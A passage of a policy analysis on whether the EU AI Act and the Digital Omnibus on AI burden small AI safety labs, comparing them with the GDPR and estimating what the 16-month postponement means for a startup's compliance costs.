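Demand for tests of dangerous capabilities will probably keep growing, and the AI Act will probably account for a small part of it. Existing contracts and commitments are strong evidence that demand will grow. The evidence that the Act's share will be small is moderate, because more enforcement could increase it. The evidence that the money will reach basic research, such as work on why models deceive people, is weak, because the contracts so far are mostly for testing and risk assessment.

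### The case against the analogy

Defenders of the AI Act can point out that it was designed to avoid some of the GDPR's problems. Most GDPR duties apply to small labs and large companies alike, while the AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems and the most capable models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of tiering, with the strictest duties reserved for the largest organisations, as India's data protection law allows. The paper describes the GDPR's measured costs as modest, citing a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits, and the heavier burden on small firms as the most reliable finding.

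This is a good reason to expect the AI Act to burden small labs less than the GDPR did. But the Act sorts organisations mainly by what they build rather than by revenue, and they still bear the cost of working out which tier they are in.

The AI Act also offers practical help, including sandboxes, real-world testing and support for small firms. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, argues that these measures will encourage innovation and that legal certainty will lower compliance costs. So far, these claims are based on the Act's provisions rather than measured results.

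The GDPR is a warning because it was also supposed to reduce uncertainty, through codes of conduct and certification. Martin and von Grafenstein report that authorities made the procedures so complicated that organisations have hardly used them, even though the law required authorities to consider small firms' needs. The AI Act's Code of Practice has already been more widely taken up, since most leading Western developers signed it. The sandboxes are still unproven.

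Another objection is that the GDPR was enforced unevenly. Johnson warns that compliance varied by industry, country and firm size, so studies measure the law as applied rather than as written. National regulators had unequal resources, and a multinational could choose its lead regulator through where it put its headquarters. Under the AI Act, the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, so conflicting national interpretations should cause fewer problems for model developers. Conflicting interpretations could still cause problems for high-risk systems, and for universities whose legal departments each read the research exemptions differently.

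The GDPR estimates are also uncertain, and most come from companies that were not doing research. Even if the two laws worked identically, nobody could responsibly apply the 26% fall in venture deals or the 18% fall in drug trials to AI safety research. The analogy is more useful for predicting who will bear the burden than how large it will be.

### Did the Digital Omnibus on AI remove burdens?

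The European Parliament presented the Digital Omnibus on AI as a simplification that would help companies comply with the AI Act while keeping the Act's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real because the Act's main problems lie in its design, not its deadlines. A startup that doesn't know which assessments it needs may still not know by the new deadline.

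Raposo also argues that uncertainty favours those with enough lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, similarly warns that complexity can become a barrier to participation. Both arguments fit the evidence that the GDPR was harder on small firms, but neither source measures the AI Act's effects.

Raposo doubts that anyone except a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold. This example matters less for safety research, because a small lab's own training runs are usually far below the threshold.

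Other critics disagreed about whether the reform went too far or not far enough. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, an industry group complained that it left the computing threshold unchanged, while the consumer organisation BEUC called it deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of Big Tech (Euronews, 2025). The following summer, industry thought the EU's wider simplification drive was too slow and digital-rights groups thought it went too far, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

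The value of the 16-month postponement depends on what happens during it. Suppose a startup with a high-risk monitoring tool must eventually spend €150,000 on compliance and pays €20,000 a year for legal advice until the rules apply. The postponement adds about €27,000 in legal fees. If the startup's cost of capital is 10% a year, paying the €150,000 later saves only about €18,000, so the delay leaves it about €9,000 worse off. But if new standards reduce the cost of compliance by 10% during the delay, the total saving rises to about €31,000, and the startup ends up about €4,000 better off.

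Raposo is therefore right that the Omnibus mostly bought time, but her word "cosmetic" is too harsh if the missing standards arrive, as the first already has. The reform also created an EU-level sandbox with priority access for small firms, and Raposo acknowledges that this is a real answer to the problem of differing national sandboxes. However, she points out that sandboxes in general protect good-faith participants from fines but not from liability for harm, and give them few other reasons to join.

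The postponement does very little for a university group or contract evaluator whose work isn't high-risk, because most of their burden comes from legal advice and waiting, which a later deadline doesn't reduce.
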